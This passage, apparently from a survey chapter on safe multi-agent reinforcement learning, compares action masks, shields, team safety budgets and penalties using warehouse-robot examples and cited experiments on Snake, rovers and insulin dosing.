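Hard constraints depend on the simulator to different degrees. A mask that stops the fetcher from packing works equally well on a real robot, because it only checks each action against a list. A shield that prevents collisions has to predict where the robot will stop. If the robot brakes within 20 centimetres in simulation but needs 30 on a real floor, the shield may permit a move that ends in a crash.

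### Permitted actions that are unsafe together

Suppose a corridor holds only one robot, and the roles of both warehouse robots permit them to enter it. The robots arrive at opposite ends on the same step, see an empty corridor, drive in and collide. Neither has left its role, so the software records no violations. Likewise, the violation rates of zero that Soulé and colleagues report for hard roles don't rule out collisions.

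If each robot's mask is set without regard to the other robot, the masks must either risk a collision or close the corridor to both, as in the earlier example of two agents choosing 0 or 1. Acting in turn, as agents do in the MOISE+MARL formalism, would help if the second robot could see that the first had already entered. Robots that move at the same time need some other way to coordinate.

One option is a fixed right of way. Adalat and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Melcer and colleagues, that starts from one safe joint action in each situation, such as both robots waiting, and adds actions to each agent's mask only if every resulting combination is safe. In the corridor, the method could let the fetcher enter, but it would then have to make the packer wait whenever both were at the entrance. The robots don't need to communicate, but the packer can't go first even when its errand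 is more urgent. Contracts and shields that check joint actions can be less restrictive.

A designer can also penalise the collision itself. The robots may then learn to take turns in the corridor without a written rule, but they have to collide to learn this, and random exploration will still cause occasional collisions afterwards.

### A safety budget for the whole team

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue that safety in a cooperative team is shared, since a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. They compare two ways of setting a budget for collisions. With individual constraints, each agent has its own budget and penalty multiplier. With a team constraint, all the agents share one budget and one multiplier, and the software estimates future costs from every agent's observations and actions. For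 a fair comparison, the individual budgets add up to the team budget.

Budgets can lead agents to stand still, because that is the easiest way to avoid collisions. Aydeniz and colleagues found that, in games with an adversary, ordinary constrained agents did this early in training and then failed the task. Agents can also learn such behaviour from penalties alone. In one task that Carr and colleagues used, an unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner that the patrolling robots couldn't reach. It received an average reward of −100, while the best policy received 991.

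Learning algorithms often encourage exploration by rewarding agents for varied actions, but a random move beside a teammate may cause a collision. Aydeniz and colleagues propose entropic exploration for constrained MARL (E2C), which instead rewards agents for unfamiliar observations. In its simplest form, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made that observation during the episode. A robot that stands still keeps seeing the same thing, so its bonus shrinks, which encourages it to move. The penalty multiplier discourages moves that lead to collisions.

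The tests of E2C covered six domains. In the main one, several rovers had to observe a point of interest together. With 6 to 10 rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as MAPPO run without any safety limit, and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50%. The team constraint worked better than individual ones as the number of rovers grew. In the games with an adversary, the two kinds of constraint produced similar results.

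The 50% reduction is relative to a team that ignored safety, so much of it may come from simply having a budget. In a rover test with a very strict budget, constrained MAPPO without an exploration bonus had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but performed much worse at the task. The bonus therefore seems to help mainly by improving how well safe agents do the task. E2C aims to limit collisions, not eliminate them, with team budgets of 20 to 75 in the main rover tests. The agents had no assigned roles, but a designer could add a team budget to hard roles to discourage the collisions that individual masks miss.

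### Taking the mask away

An agent trained with an action mask doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden actions, because they receive no gradient. Suppose three actions have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a mask forbids the first. Training raises the second logit to 3 and lowers the third to −2, so the agent chooses the second action 99% of the time. The forbidden logit is still 2, so if the designer removes the mask, the agent will take the forbidden action 27% of the time. In a real network, the forbidden logit may also drift as training changes the features that all the actions share, and the reward does nothing to lower it.

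Zabounidis and colleagues found evidence of this inside trained networks. They measured the correlation between a network's internal features in situations where an action was valid and in situations where it was not. Under an exact mask, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1, so the network had learned little about the difference. Even in an easy task, where agents had to pass through doors along a corridor, agents trained with the mask scored 0.9 to 1 with it and 0.1 to 0.3 without it. Training the network to predict which actions were valid reduced the correlation to about 0.4 and produced predictions that a designer can inspect and correct.

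How the designer removes the constraint also affects safety. Carr and colleagues switched off some agents' shields after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. These agents averaged 1,867 violations in training and 502 afterwards, compared with 1,023 afterwards for agents that never had a shield. For other agents, the probability of applying the shield fell gradually from 1 to 0. They averaged 27 violations in training and 5 afterwards. Gradually lowering a role's constraint hardness from 1 to 0 in MOISE+MARL would work in much the same way, exposing the agent to the consequences of violations while the mask still blocked most of them. This could suit roles that exist for efficiency, but five violations may be too many if each one can injure someone.

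A designer can also penalise the agent for trying to take blocked actions, in the hope that it learns the rule without breaking it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of the video game Snake. They subtracted 100 from the agent's reward for every action the shield blocked. The table gives the number of wins for an agent whose reward encouraged risky attacks, in tests that appear to have used 1,000 games each:

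| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

In tests without a shield, the agent trained without one won the most games. It had learned about danger by losing, since each defeat carried a penalty of 100. Penalties for blocked actions helped the agents trained with a shield, but they still won fewer games, possibly because a shielded agent learns that an action is bad but never sees what follows, so it doesn't learn how to recover from a risky position. In tests with the shield, all four agents did about equally well.

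Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, had more success with a similar combination. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their filter limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle to a fixed multiple of its distance. If the multiple is 2 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2. An additional penalty applies when the robot proposes a movement that the filter has to correct, and it generally increases with the size of the correction. These are the shares of 1,000 test environments in which the robot reached its goal:

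| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor additional penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Additional penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the robot that had trained with only the filter did worse than the one that had trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. Adding the penalty during training solved most of this problem. The penalty may have worked better than in Snake because it applied well before a collision and varied with the size of the error, but the tasks and algorithms also differ. Without the filter, the robot that had trained with both did only slightly better than the one that had trained with the penalty alone, so the filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training.

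All these experiments on removing constraints involve one learning agent. In a team, removing one agent's mask can also endanger agents that keep theirs. In the runner and holders example, a holder without a mask could leave its plate and trap the runner, even if the runner still has its mask.

### Penalties in unfamiliar conditions

An agent trained with penalties doesn't depend on a mask, but it has learned to avoid violations only in the conditions it encountered in training. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated diabetes patients, who differed in how strongly they responded to insulin. The agents couldn't observe this difference directly. They were trained with eight safe learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals while keeping blood glucose within a healthy range, and were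 then given new patients. Policies that had stayed within their safety limits in training often broke them with the new patients.

The number of agents in a team can also change after training. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained teams of three and then tested larger teams on maps of the same size. The paper's method, which builds safety constraints into the control of the robots, remained safe as the maps became more crowded, while the comparison methods did not.

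A role is often simpler than a collision rule, so an agent may carry it over to new conditions more easily. For example, a packer that has learned never to fetch may need to know little about the warehouse layout to follow that rule. But if its role depends on what it sees, a new shelf or a different camera angle could make it misjudge which actions are permitted. A mask that uses the same faulty observation would be wrong in the same way.

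### Keeping the constraint after training

The simplest way to avoid the problems of removing a constraint is to keep it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same safety filter in training and deployment as critical. The agent then trains with the filter's corrections and can learn strategies that seldom need correcting. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter doesn't have to prevent the agent from learning the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. This result doesn't help if a badly written role excludes a better policy that is also safe.

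A designer can instead train with penalties and add a shield afterwards, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) warns that the agent may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield, so the shield's corrections can reduce performance more than if the agent had trained with it. In the Snake experiment, however, the agent that trained without a shield and received one afterwards won 913 games, slightly more than the 906 won by the agent that trained with the same kind of shield and no penalties. The agent that trained without a shield had already learned to avoid many collisions, so the shield may have had little to correct.

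Kwon and colleagues also added a shield after training. It forecasts each patient's glucose for the actions the policy is most likely to recommend, and makes risky ones less likely. With two of the stronger algorithms, this increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%. But the shield subtracts a finite amount from a risky action's logit, so the action keeps a small probability. It also relies on a learned forecast, which it adapts to each patient using recent data. The shield can therefore reduce violations among unfamiliar patients, but can't rule them out.

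Adding a constraint after training can also disrupt coordination. If the warehouse robots have learned to swap jobs, masking only the fetcher's out-of-role actions leaves the team with nothing, and a new penalty that changed only the fetcher's behaviour would do the same. Masking both robots restores the 8, provided that each can still do the job it was originally given.
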